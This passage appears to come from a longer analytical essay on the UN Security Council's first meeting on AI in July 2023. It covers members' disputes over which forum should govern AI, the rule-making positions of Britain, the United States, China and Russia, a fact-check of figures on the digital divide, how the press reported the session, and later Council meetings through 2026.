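Pérez Loose of Ecuador was the only speaker to cite resolution 2518, which his country had co-sponsored in March 2020. In it, the Council supported more use of new technologies to help peacekeepers understand the dangers around them. He said that these technologies must include AI. The Council had adopted the resolution unanimously, so Russia had already voted for part of what its delegate now questioned.

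Other members described jobs the Council might do:

- Malta saw "an important anticipatory role", in which the Council would watch developments closely and deal with threats in good time.
- Switzerland wanted it to monitor AI proactively, guided by what the General Assembly decided about the legal framework, and to encourage UN missions to use AI responsibly.
- The United States welcomed discussion of "when and how to take action" against governments or other groups that misused AI to undermine peace.
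- China suggested in-depth studies of AI in conflicts.

The American phrase came closest to the Council's real powers, which include sanctions and arms embargoes, but DeLaurentis didn't say what kind of misuse would justify them. Most states would probably support such measures against an armed group that used AI to attack a UN convoy, but they would agree much less about a government that used it to spread false stories before a neighbour's election.

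Sharaf of the United Arab Emirates recalled that states had created the UN and the Council only after the Second World War, and he asked members not to "wait for the moment of crisis" this time. He argued effectively for acting early, but not specifically for acting in the Council, since he had asked member states in general to agree on the rules. The Council is better known for responding to crises than for preparing for them, and it can meet within hours when one begins.

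The two sides therefore disagreed less than the argument about forums suggested. Brazil and Switzerland both assigned rule-making to the Assembly and monitoring to the Council. They differed mainly over whether the Council should look for threats or wait for incidents. Ghana wanted the Council to continue its work on digital technology in peacekeeping. Only Russia questioned the meeting itself. It had forced a vote on the agenda before a meeting on Ukraine in January 2022, but did not do so this time. It would probably have lost, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes.

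This division of labour leaves a gap, however, because neither the bodies that the Assembly later created nor the expert group in Geneva deals with military AI as a whole. In September 2025 Guterres was still urging governments to start a dedicated process on military AI. Until they do, the Council has good reason to discuss subjects such as AI that recommends targets, even if another body should eventually write the rules.

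### How views of the forum have changed

Council presidents largely settled the question by holding more meetings. The United States put AI on the programme in December 2024, South Korea in September 2025 and France in September 2026. Newsit's Greek report *Οι επικεφαλής του AI ενημερώνουν τον ΟΗΕ* (2026) says that an unnamed European diplomat told Reuters before the French meeting that these issues clearly fell within the Council's remit. The diplomat's central question was whether algorithms reacting to one another might someday start a war. That possibility is still speculative, but it is the kind of specific connection that Polyanskiy had found missing from the British note.

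The Stimson Center raised a different doubt after the 2025 debate, noting that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945 and that the UN designed many of its procedures in the age of telegrams. But slowness is little reason to prefer the General Assembly, which took two years after the 2023 meeting to set up its scientific panel.

China has become keener on a role for the Council. In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the Council was "duty-bound to assist in global AI governance", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). This went further than Zhang's suggestion of studies, although Ma still wanted the UN as a whole to be the main channel. A year later China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the Council to call for emergency response mechanisms, according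 to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

Brazil left the Council at the end of 2023, and there is no clear sign that its position has changed. It later supported treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which is consistent with its preference for larger forums.

Russia has changed its account of the danger from AI more than its view of whether the Council is the right forum. In September 2025 Polyanskiy himself told the Council that an AI race might "cause existential risks, like the arms race", according to TASS's *Russia's permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. That warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has only an artificial connection with peace and security.

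By September 2026 Russia had a new argument for leaving AI to specialised forums. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that Western countries dominated the Council and that developing countries would go largely unheard there, according to the Russian news agency RAPSI. He was right that Africa and Latin America are badly represented, since neither has a permanent seat. But only about six of the fifteen members that year were Western, too few to pass a resolution alone, and Russia could veto any it disliked.

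Repkin also said that Russia did not object in principle to multilateral dialogue on what AI means for international peace and security, as long as it was between governments, open to all and based on consensus. Two months later Russia took its own AI resolution, which excluded military uses, to a committee of the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat. The committee adopted it without consensus, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions, according to CNews, a Russian technology site.

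## What the major powers and developing countries wanted from AI rules

Governments also disagreed about what rules on AI should prevent. Just before the meeting, Security Council Report expected some members to stress threats to human rights, such as AI surveillance, and others to stress the widening technological gap between rich and poor countries, and they did. The United States and Britain worried that governments might use AI against their own citizens, while China and Russia complained about how powerful states treat other countries. Most developing countries wanted a larger share of the technology, but they differed over how strict regulation should be.

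### Four national programmes

Britain wanted AI to be open, responsible, secure and resilient. In *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, the published text of his speech, Cleverly described open AI as supporting freedom and democracy, and responsible AI as respecting the rule of law and human rights. He described secure AI as safe and predictable by design, with safeguards for property rights, privacy and national security. Resilient AI would be trusted by the public, with critical systems protected.

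Cleverly's use of "open" was unusual, since programmers normally call a model open if anyone can download it. His meaning is hard to apply, because the same translation software can serve a parliament or a secret police force. Predictability is easier to test. He didn't say whether any of the four principles should become law, but the concept note suggests Britain wanted light regulation. Woodward wrote in it that a good environment for innovation was "a societal imperative" and cited a forecast that the generative AI market would grow from $40 billion in 2022 to $1.3 trillion by 2032.

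The United States mostly described what it was doing at home. President Biden had met leading AI companies on 4 May to stress their responsibility for safety, and NIST had issued voluntary guidelines. DeLaurentis also cited the White House's "blueprint for an AI bill of rights" of October 2022, a set of principles that could not be enforced in court. His firmest demand was of governments: "No Member State should use AI to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people."

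The United States offered guidelines for companies and a prohibition for governments, but the prohibition had no means of enforcement. One reason to treat them differently is that only a government can imprison its critics. But companies can also disempower people, for example by using software that unfairly rejects their job applications, and the blueprint partly addressed such cases.

Zhang made five points for China. China Daily (2023) called them "five principles", although in the UN Security Council's record he introduced them more modestly as "preliminary observations":

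1. Put ethics first, and develop AI for people's benefit.
2. Keep AI safe and controllable.
3. Give developing countries equal access to AI and more say in decisions about it.
4. Cooperate openly across borders, and oppose "exclusive clubs, decoupling and disconnection".
5. Use AI for peaceful purposes, above all for development.

Under the first, Zhang added that countries should be free to build systems of governance "in line with their own national conditions". This lets each government decide what counts as ethical, though it is reasonable up to a point because countries differ in their laws and in what their regulators can do. On 13 July, five days before the meeting, China had issued rules requiring public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that incites people to subvert state power.

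Those rules made China the only one of the four powers with binding regulation written specifically for generative AI. The South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’* described the rules as more supportive of the industry than China's earlier curbs. It also quoted Mark Warner, who chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, as saying in June that China was "very much ahead of the game" in regulating its own AI. Clark had praised the same rules to the Council because they involved safety testing, though they could also be an example of the censorship that DeLaurentis condemned.

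Russia wanted states to lead in making AI rules. Polyanskiy said any self-regulation by companies must comply with the laws of each country where they operate. He rejected supranational oversight and the "extraterritorial imposition of norms", in which one country's rules bind people or companies in another. He said universal agreements were possible, but only between sovereign states on an equal footing.

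His one example of Russian regulation, a code of ethics drawn up by the country's big technology companies, did not fit this programme very well. The code is not legally binding, and foreign companies may join it. It is formally close to the American approach that Russia distrusted, but a Russian company has much less freedom to refuse its government, so a voluntary code may matter less there than an informal instruction from the government.

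### China's complaint about "small clubs"

Zhang accused certain developed countries of seeking "technological hegemony", building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing other countries' technological development. The UN's translation uses the plural, but the South China Morning Post translated him as accusing only one country. Either is possible because Chinese nouns usually don't show number. The difference is whether he was accusing only the United States or its allies as well.

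The main background was the export controls that the United States announced on 7 October 2022. American companies design most of the advanced chips used to train large AI models. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), sellers needed a licence to send advanced computing chips to China, or equipment to Chinese factories that made chips above set technical thresholds. Officials would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and judge foreign-owned ones case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories develop or produce chips. Some restrictions covered goods made outside the United States.

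The US government said China used these chips for advanced weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. Thea Rozman Kendler, a senior official, said China was using its supercomputing "to monitor, track, and surveil their own citizens". The government also had a broader aim. Officials at a public briefing on 13 October linked the controls to a policy of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to the American law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). The phrase came from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser.

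The evidence supports the core of China's charge, because the United States deliberately created technological barriers and wanted to stay ahead. It doesn't establish malice, since a government may reasonably refuse to sell a rival the means to build better weapons, although the controls inevitably hurt civilian research too. Zhang's claim that countries acted "under different pretexts" is weaker, because American officials were open about wanting a lead.

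The complaint about "clubs" also had some basis. The Netherlands had announced its own restrictions on chipmaking equipment in June, and Japan's were due to take effect on 23 July, five days after the meeting. The G7, a group of rich democracies that includes Britain, France, Japan and the United States, was discussing rules for generative AI without China. But China was using trade barriers itself. On 3 July it had announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips.

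Zhang presented the complaint as one on behalf of developing countries, which was less convincing in July 2023 than it later became. The October 2022 controls were aimed at China, and most poor countries lacked the money and electricity for large data centres whether or not they could get licensed chips. In October 2023 the United States extended its licensing requirements to more than forty other countries, and in January 2025 it published a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

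DeLaurentis spoke immediately after Zhang and didn't respond to the accusation.

### Russia's charges of censorship

Polyanskiy accused American intelligence services of interfering in the work of US technology companies, manipulating the algorithms that decide which posts people see, and tracking users through features built into their devices. He also said that Meta, the owner of Facebook, permitted calls for killing Russians, and that platforms blocked "truths that hurt". His mission's English text has him saying that such facts come to light "on a regular basis", but the only example he gave the Council was Meta.

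The charge against Meta is partly true. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the company temporarily allowed users in some countries to post messages such as "death to the Russian invaders". Meta said that under its normal rules it would have removed posts by ordinary Ukrainians expressing anger at an invading army, and that it still banned credible threats against Russian civilians. Critics can fairly object that Meta made this exception for one war and not for others. But people at the company made the decision, so the exception is poor evidence about AI.

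The surveillance charge has a stronger basis. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency obtained users' data from American technology companies. The companies denied giving it direct access to their servers. Journalists later reported that the agency had also intercepted and modified network equipment on its way to customers. All of this was about a decade old by 2023, and again had little to do with AI.

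The best evidence on moderation came from an American court case. On 4 July 2023, two weeks before the meeting, a federal judge in Louisiana ordered many US officials to stop pressing social media companies to remove lawful posts. The government argued that it had only tried to persuade the companies and that they made their own decisions. The Supreme Court overturned the order in 2024 because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it didn't decide whether the pressure was illegal. Officials had clearly contacted the companies about posts they wanted removed, but this is much less than intelligence officers controlling the algorithms. In 2022 Facebook also removed fake accounts that promoted American interests, which Meta linked to people associated with the US military. A company taking orders from the intelligence services would be unlikely to do that.

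Polyanskiy was the last delegate to speak, and nobody answered him. Delegates could have replied that Russia had blocked Facebook and Instagram in March 2022 and made it a crime to spread what the authorities considered false information about the army. This doesn't disprove his charges, but it suggests what "state-led" regulation of online speech would look like in Russia.

### Checking the digital-divide figures

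Polyanskiy also said that people who predicted new wealth from AI "carefully avoided" the question of who would receive it. This was unfair to several earlier speakers, including Gonçalves and Zhang, who had raised that question that morning. He then read out figures on unequal access to digital technology.

According to the UN's record, he took the figures from Guterres's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, but that report dates from 2020 and couldn't have contained figures for 2022. Most of the figures match *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), a policy brief that Guterres issued in May 2023. Readers can also check the statistics on internet use against *Measuring digital development* (2022), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

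| Claim in the UN's record | Figure in the source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 89% of people in Europe have internet access | 89% used the internet in 2022 (ITU) | Correct |
| 25% do in low-income countries | 26% (ITU) | Very close |
| A smartphone costs over 40% of an average monthly income in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa | The same (United Nations) | Matches |
| Mobile data costs African users over three times the global average | 5.0% of average income in Africa, 1.5% worldwide (ITU) | Correct as a share of income |
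| Almost two thirds of global commerce and services is on digital platforms | Almost two thirds of services trade is "digitally deliverable" (United Nations) | Wrong |
| Fewer than half of countries support citizens in gaining digital skills | Fewer than half track those skills (United Nations) | Wrong |
| Technology billionaires had $2.1 trillion in 2022 | The same (United Nations) | Matches |

The mistake about commerce was partly the translator's, since the Russian mission's English text correctly limits the figure to trade in services, which excludes goods such as oil and cars. The mistake about skills appears in both versions and matters more, because a government may teach people to use computers without measuring how many have learned.

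His general point was still sound, and the gap has not closed. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) puts internet use at 94% in high-income countries and 23% in low-income ones. The low-income figure is lower than in 2022, but this doesn't necessarily mean people went offline, because ITU revises its estimates and the list of low-income countries changes.

National averages also hide large gaps within countries. In Africa in 2022, 64% of people in cities used the internet, compared with 23% in the countryside. In low-income countries, 32% of men and 21% of women did. Building a chatbot takes much more than an internet connection, so these figures mainly indicate who could use one.

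### What developing countries asked for

Mozambique's Gonçalves said that AI needs data, computing power, electricity, skills and infrastructure, and that these "are not evenly distributed across the globe". He feared that AI would reinforce inequalities and so become a source of conflict. His account of the divide was better than Russia's because it explained why a country could get everybody online and still depend on foreign companies for AI.

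Guterres had warned in his May brief that many developing countries might supply raw data and then pay for the services that companies built with it. Gonçalves wanted privacy and data protection laws based on the human right to privacy. Such laws would give people some control over what companies take, but a country would still need computers to use the data itself.

His main remedy was a "global digital pact" under which advanced countries would share technological knowledge with those at an early stage. Governments adopted a similar agreement in 2024, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, in which they promised "targeted efforts to address the needs of developing countries", especially the poorest, landlocked and small island states. But the compact is not a treaty, so rich countries have no legal duty under it to share anything. Shared knowledge would also help least with the most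 expensive needs, electricity and computing power.

Sharaf, of the United Arab Emirates, was more worried about too much regulation. He said that research in emerging countries was critical to their growth and that they needed "flexibility and agile regulation". He had a good case, because complicated rules would burden a small firm in Nairobi more than a large American one. But the Emirates is richer than most developing countries, and Sharaf was speaking partly for a producer of AI. A government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi had released its own language model, Falcon, two months before.

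Ecuador, by contrast, called for a legally binding international framework. Pérez Loose said that ethical principles and responsible behaviour were "indispensable but not sufficient". Ecuador had no large AI companies to protect, and it would have little power to make foreign ones change their products. A treaty would let it rely on those companies' home governments to enforce the rules.

Pérez Loose didn't say which uses of AI his proposed framework should cover, apart from his separate conditions for banning autonomous weapons. He also didn't explain why the United States or China would accept it. A treaty without either country would mostly bind countries that use AI but don't make it, although those countries could still agree on conditions for selling AI in their markets.

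Ecuador and the Emirates could have supported the same agreement if it set strict rules for a few dangerous uses and left ordinary products to national law. They disagreed because the Emirates were more worried about missing out on an AI industry, and Ecuador about having no protection from one.

Ghana and Gabon were more concerned with who took part. Ghana wanted technology companies and academics to be involved alongside governments, and citizens' rights to be at the core of any ethical principles. It also linked digital policy to the African Union's plans for a continental free trade area. Gabon wanted the UN to act as guarantor of international governance, and called for national rules and education programmes, especially for young people. Wider participation would make rules fairer, but a government gains little from taking part if it has nobody who can assess a technical proposal.

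### European rules in preparation

France and Malta pointed to laws they were already helping to write in the European Union. France also mentioned the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation that includes Britain, Switzerland and Albania. De Rivière said the rules would "govern and support" AI.

Frazier of Malta said her country had been developing an ethical framework aligned with EU guidelines since 2019. Its four principles were to put people first, respect laws and human rights, maximise benefits while reducing risks, and follow emerging international standards. These were no more precise than Britain's four, but Malta was also negotiating the EU's AI Act, which would turn some of the same aims into legal duties. Frazier wanted international agreements, too, to go beyond values to their "practical realization".

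Regional law was a realistic way to get binding rules, because EU members had courts and regulators to enforce them. It could also influence foreign developers, who have to comply if they want European customers. Every country sets conditions for products sold in its market, although Russia might well call the EU's rules extraterritorial.

The EU and the Council of Europe finished their texts in 2024. As part of its support for AI, France had joined Germany and Italy in November 2023 in arguing that the EU's AI Act should use codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models, but the final Act kept binding rules. The Council of Europe's convention is the closest yet to Ecuador's framework, because it is a treaty that countries outside Europe can join. But it exempts national defence and gives governments considerable choice in how they apply it to private companies.

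### Shared words and different aims

Several members agreed that AI should be human-centred, but they meant different things by it. Takei of Japan meant that AI should be consistent with democratic values and human rights, so that it would "not be a tool for rulers". Zhang of China used "people-centred" to mean that AI should benefit humankind, which a government could claim to achieve without giving people any rights against it. An AI system that monitors a whole city to reduce crime might therefore meet China's standard but not Japan's.

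Britain and China had different ideas of what "open" meant. Cleverly wanted AI to support open societies, while Zhang wanted technology to cross borders without political barriers. Britain could therefore see a refusal to sell surveillance technology as defending openness, while to China it could be an attack on openness.

International law had wide support, including from Brazil, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and Ecuador. DeLaurentis mentioned it in connection with military AI. Neither Zhang nor Polyanskiy used the phrase, though both appealed to sovereignty, which is one of its basic principles. The United States emphasized human rights, which limit how a government may treat its own people. Governments can invoke sovereignty to oppose foreign enforcement of those limits, so a general promise to respect international law would leave the main dispute unresolved.

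All four powers accepted some role for the UN, but they differed on what it should be. China wanted the UN to coordinate new principles, while Russia preferred to continue the existing expert groups.

The vague common language had some use. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills, which the United States supported. Each government accepted the other's priorities as long as the text was non-binding and left out military AI.

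### The four powers' positions in late 2026

Britain has put more emphasis on security and, on paper, has moved towards binding law. In September 2024 the government signed the Council of Europe's convention, which went further than anything Cleverly had asked countries to do. But in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration from an AI summit in Paris, partly because it thought the text said too little about national security. It also promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but it still relies mainly on existing regulators.

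The United States has changed its position most since the meeting. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. That September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. Polyanskiy had said something similar in 2023, though he wanted states to lead rather than companies, as Kratsios did. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. That weakens the argument that such sales are too dangerous to allow.

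China still makes this complaint and has built a diplomatic programme around it. In October 2023 Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative. At the Council in December 2024, ambassador Fu Cong opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu similarly criticised "unilateralism and protectionism", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Chinese companies have also released powerful models that anyone can download, which gives developing countries a practical reason to listen to China. But a fairer distribution of computing power would require both China and the United States to share theirs.

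Russia still wants governments to control AI and objects to any authority above them. Its November 2026 resolution on civilian AI showed that it would promote its own approach through the General Assembly even without the consensus it had asked for.

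## How the session was reported and received

Readers of the news reports would have learned little about these differences between governments. The news agencies each covered a meeting of more than two hours in a few hundred words, building their stories around one or two striking lines.

### The news agencies and the record

The Associated Press led with Clark. In its headline, as carried by ClickOrlando, an executive told the Council that "big tech can't be trusted to guarantee AI safety". Clark didn't use those words. According to the Council's record, he said that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors". The phrase closest to the AP's came from Zeng, who was talking about software when he said that AI tools "cannot be trusted as responsible agents".

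The AP's paraphrase that companies "can't be trusted" is partly fair. Clark wanted testing so that companies could "earn the trust of the world", which implies that they hadn't earned it yet. But "can't be trusted" sounds like an accusation of bad faith, and his argument also applies to honest companies, because nobody can guarantee a system that nobody knows how to test. The AP also reported that he wanted the world to come together to prevent misuse, when he had asked governments to build up their own capacity and make AI development "a shared endeavour". VOA's *UN Security Council Debates Virtues, Failings of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quoted his sentence correctly. *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development* (2023), from IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, quoted part of it correctly.

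The Reuters report, as carried by Global News in *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023), began with China's view that AI should not become a "runaway horse" and the American warning against using it to censor or repress people. The South China Morning Post used the same phrase in its headline, *China says AI should not become ‘runaway horse’*. In the UN's translation, Zhang wanted to prevent AI "from running away from us like a wild horse". He was speaking Chinese and was probably using a common idiom for a wild horse that has slipped its reins, so each version translates only half of the idiom.

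The choice of quotations matters more than the wording. Zhang was talking about technology escaping human control, and DeLaurentis named no country, but side by side their remarks read like an exchange between two rivals. The Global News version omits Zhang's sharpest criticism, which was of developed countries that sought "technological hegemony".

VOA made some smaller mistakes. It quoted Sharaf as saying that AI was "outpacing at breakneck speed", omitting "Moore's law" (the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every 18 months) after "outpacing". It put Zeng's remarks under the heading "AI as human labor", which was Clark's analogy. It quoted a sentence by Cleverly about global cooperation that isn't in the record and may have come from a press release. Many other differences between press reports and the record are not errors, because the UN's editors tidy what people say.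 The UN labels the record "provisional" and invites delegations to correct it.

The Geneva-based DiploFoundation used its own AI system instead of a human author to write Digital Watch's *The UN Security Council session on AI for peace and security* (2023). It published the results without correcting the spelling mistakes and warned readers that it couldn't guarantee their accuracy.

### The Chinese coverage

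Chinese state media led with Zhang, China's ambassador to the UN. CGTN (2023), an English-language state channel, began with him calling AI a "double-edged sword" and supporting a central role for the UN. In China Daily, Minlu Zhang's *Chinese envoy calls for multilateralism in AI governance* (2023) gave most prominence to the ambassador's appeal for international dialogue. Xinhua's *UN envoy calls for AI balance of power* (2023) opened in nearly the same words, but its headline was more misleading. The ambassador represented China, not the UN, and the phrase "balance of power" was Clark's, not his. Clark used it about AI's developers and the citizens of the world.

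Like the Chinese coverage, UN News' *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart* (2023) led with its own side, the UN Secretary-General. Chinese outlets also reported other speakers. China Daily included Guterres's support for a new UN entity in a story mainly about Zhang's five points, and CGTN quoted Cleverly. But someone who saw only their headlines could easily have concluded that China had set the direction of the meeting, although Zhang was one of fifteen delegates and the fifth to speak.

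Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, published Zeng's speech on 19 July as *AI for the good of international peace and security*. This version lacks the words "personal view", which he had used to introduce his remarks to the Council, though readers would probably have taken a signed article as his own opinion anyway. More interestingly, the paper printed a warning about human extinction that China's ambassador had not made. The government evidently saw no need to keep the subject out of the press, though it didn't necessarily agree with Zeng.

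Village Voice News carried what appears to be another Global Times story. In it, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences warned against countries "isolating ourselves due to vicious competition", much as Zhang had opposed "decoupling". Zeng said that the five permanent members especially should set an example, which he had asked of the whole Council in the Chamber.

### What campaigners wanted

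UNA-UK, a British charity that promotes the UN, had good reason to expect a discussion of weapons, because Woodward had told its representative Ben Donaldson earlier in July that the "two big areas of concern" would be autonomous and nuclear weapons. But at the meeting Cleverly referred only briefly to accountability for lethal decisions in battle. The charity promised in *UN Security Council holds first ever debate on AI, peace and security* (2023) to find out what had happened. It considered the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons a dead end, and hoped that Britain would take the subject to the General Assembly that autumn and use its AI safety summit to build support.

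Austria took the issue of autonomous weapons to the General Assembly instead, and Britain voted for its resolution. The declaration from Britain's November summit did not mention such weapons. UNA-UK was slightly too harsh about the Geneva talks, because the expert group there did agree on elements of an instrument, though only three years later.

UNA-UK also dismissed Russia's objection to duplicating the UN's work as "a common tactic used to stifle progress". Yet the charity was proposing a kind of duplication. It wanted a second forum because the first was blocked, which is a good reason to duplicate work and a better answer to Russia's objection than questioning Russia's motives.

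Nik Samoylov of the Campaign for AI Safety, who wrote its newsletter, called the meeting "a great start" but demanded a moratorium on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Nobody in the Chamber had proposed one. A petition for a global moratorium that he was promoting in Britain had only 36 signatures, and another of his petitions had just closed with 69. By September 2026, the idea of halting AI development was familiar enough for the White House's science adviser to reject it in front of the Council.

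### Did the members agree?

The most optimistic reading came from Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future. Three days after the meeting, Glenn (2023), in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, found broad agreement on international governance. Several of his claims don't match the record:

| What Glenn wrote | What speakers told the Council |
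|---|---|
| "Essentially all countries" wanted an international system to share AI's benefits and prevent its threats | Most wanted common rules or principles, but they ranged from a treaty to voluntary guidelines |
| All but Russia "seemed to endorse" a global framework provided by the UN | Brazil, China, France, Gabon, Ghana, Japan and Switzerland clearly gave the UN a part in rule-making; Britain listed UN agencies beside the G7 and G20, and the United States promoted its own declaration |
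| No one mentioned government AI programmes | Malta said that "governmental and non-governmental actors" were racing to be first |
| Several nations wanted the Summit of the Future to discuss AI governance | France was the only Council member to mention the summit, though Guterres did too |

Glenn was right that nearly everyone wanted AI's benefits spread and its dangers limited, but governments can want that without agreeing on who should make the rules or whether anyone should enforce them. His claim about government AI is wrong as he put it, although he had a point, because Malta made only a passing remark and nobody discussed what would happen if a state rather than a company built the most powerful system.

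Glenn's best criticism was that speakers didn't distinguish between narrow AI (which does particular jobs), general AI and superintelligence, which only Zeng mentioned. The distinction matters because a test that works for a narrow system may be useless for one more capable than the people testing it. Glenn also reported a colleague's view that the discussion was far better than earlier UN meetings on the Global Digital Compact.

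### Those who saw little result

The OWP wrote that the permanent members had given Guterres's proposed agency a "muted reaction". It cited only China, Russia and Britain, and the British comment came from an interview after the meeting, in which Cleverly told Al Jazeera that nobody could know the most effective way to regulate AI. The description also fits France and the United States, since neither mentioned the agency, but it is too mild for Russia, which rejected supranational oversight outright. The ten elected members were no more enthusiastic about a new body than the permanent members.

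The OWP concluded that states should concentrate on urgent problems on which they already agreed. It cited Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. He had told the BBC that governments should focus on banning AI from the command and control of nuclear weapons.

This advice was only partly right. Biden and Xi found common ground on nuclear weapons in 2024, but the United States and Russia later opposed the General Assembly's broader resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly had meanwhile created its scientific panel and Global Dialogue without a vote. The permanent members cared more about nuclear command than about a panel that could only write reports, so a narrow subject was not necessarily easier to agree on.

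The technology news site Verdict (2023) reported that members "did not reach any concrete action but agreed on the risks". The first part is correct, but members agreed on the risks only in the sense that they named many of the same dangers. Russia and Brazil both doubted that AI was mainly a security problem.

Verdict also wrote, incorrectly, that the Council had called for states to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. Guterres had named the nuclear agency, but only as one of three possible models.

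### Diplomatic standing or only speeches

Speakers at later Council meetings treated July 2023 as a starting point. In December 2024 Guterres reminded members that he had briefed them then, and repeated a line about the speed of change. In 2023 he had said, "Never again will technological innovation move as slowly as today." In 2024, according to the UN Security Council's record, he said that technology "will never move in the future as slowly as it is moving today". Kariuki recalled that Britain had convened the first meeting. South Korea's Hwang referred to what "many of us pointed out" at it, although his country was not on the Council at the time. Russia's Nebenzia recalled "the previous discussion", but said that members were far from unanimous about the threats. In September 2025 Guterres told the UN Security Council (2025) that AI was "no longer a distant horizon". CADE's *UN Security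 Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reported that members again differed over central and national governance. A year later the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, echoed Clark in saying that governments could not leave the protection of the public to technology companies, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Reuters' account of that meeting, carried by Arab News, summed up the 2023 session with the same two lines, the runaway horse and the American warning.

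These references, and the rank of the people who chaired later meetings on AI, are fair evidence that the first meeting gave the subject some diplomatic standing. The American secretary of state chaired in 2024, South Korea's president in 2025 and the French foreign minister in 2026. South Korea made its meeting the signature event of its Council presidency and held it as an open debate, in which states outside the Council can also speak, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The speeches from the first meeting have also acquired some official weight. AGORA, an American archive of AI laws and policies, holds a copy of Zhang's *Remarks by Ambassador Zhang Jun at the UN Security Council Briefing* (2023) and classes it as a government document "not yet enacted", which is an odd category for a speech.

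It is much harder to show that the British meeting caused the later ones. The Netherlands and South Korea had already held a summit on military AI in February 2023, and after ChatGPT's release another Council president would probably have put AI on the programme within a year or two. Britain's clearest legacy is the format. In 2024 and 2025, as in 2023, the Council heard the Secretary-General, then two AI experts, then a long series of prepared statements.

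The meeting produced only speeches, as critics complained, but Woodward's letter had promised only "a briefing", so the lack of a decision was not a failure by Britain's own standard. A stronger criticism is that nobody arranged a follow-up. Guterres and Zeng had each made a request of the Council, but Woodward closed the session by thanking the speakers and announced no next step.

After a briefing that Switzerland organised in October 2024, the Council issued a presidential statement on science. The Council said it was determined to take more systematic account of scientific advances that might affect peace and security. That December, the Swiss delegate described the statement to the Council as part of a wider effort to anticipate the effects of technologies such as AI. Presidential statements require the consent of all fifteen members, so they carry more weight than one delegate's speech,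 but this one did not give the Council a regular source of advice.
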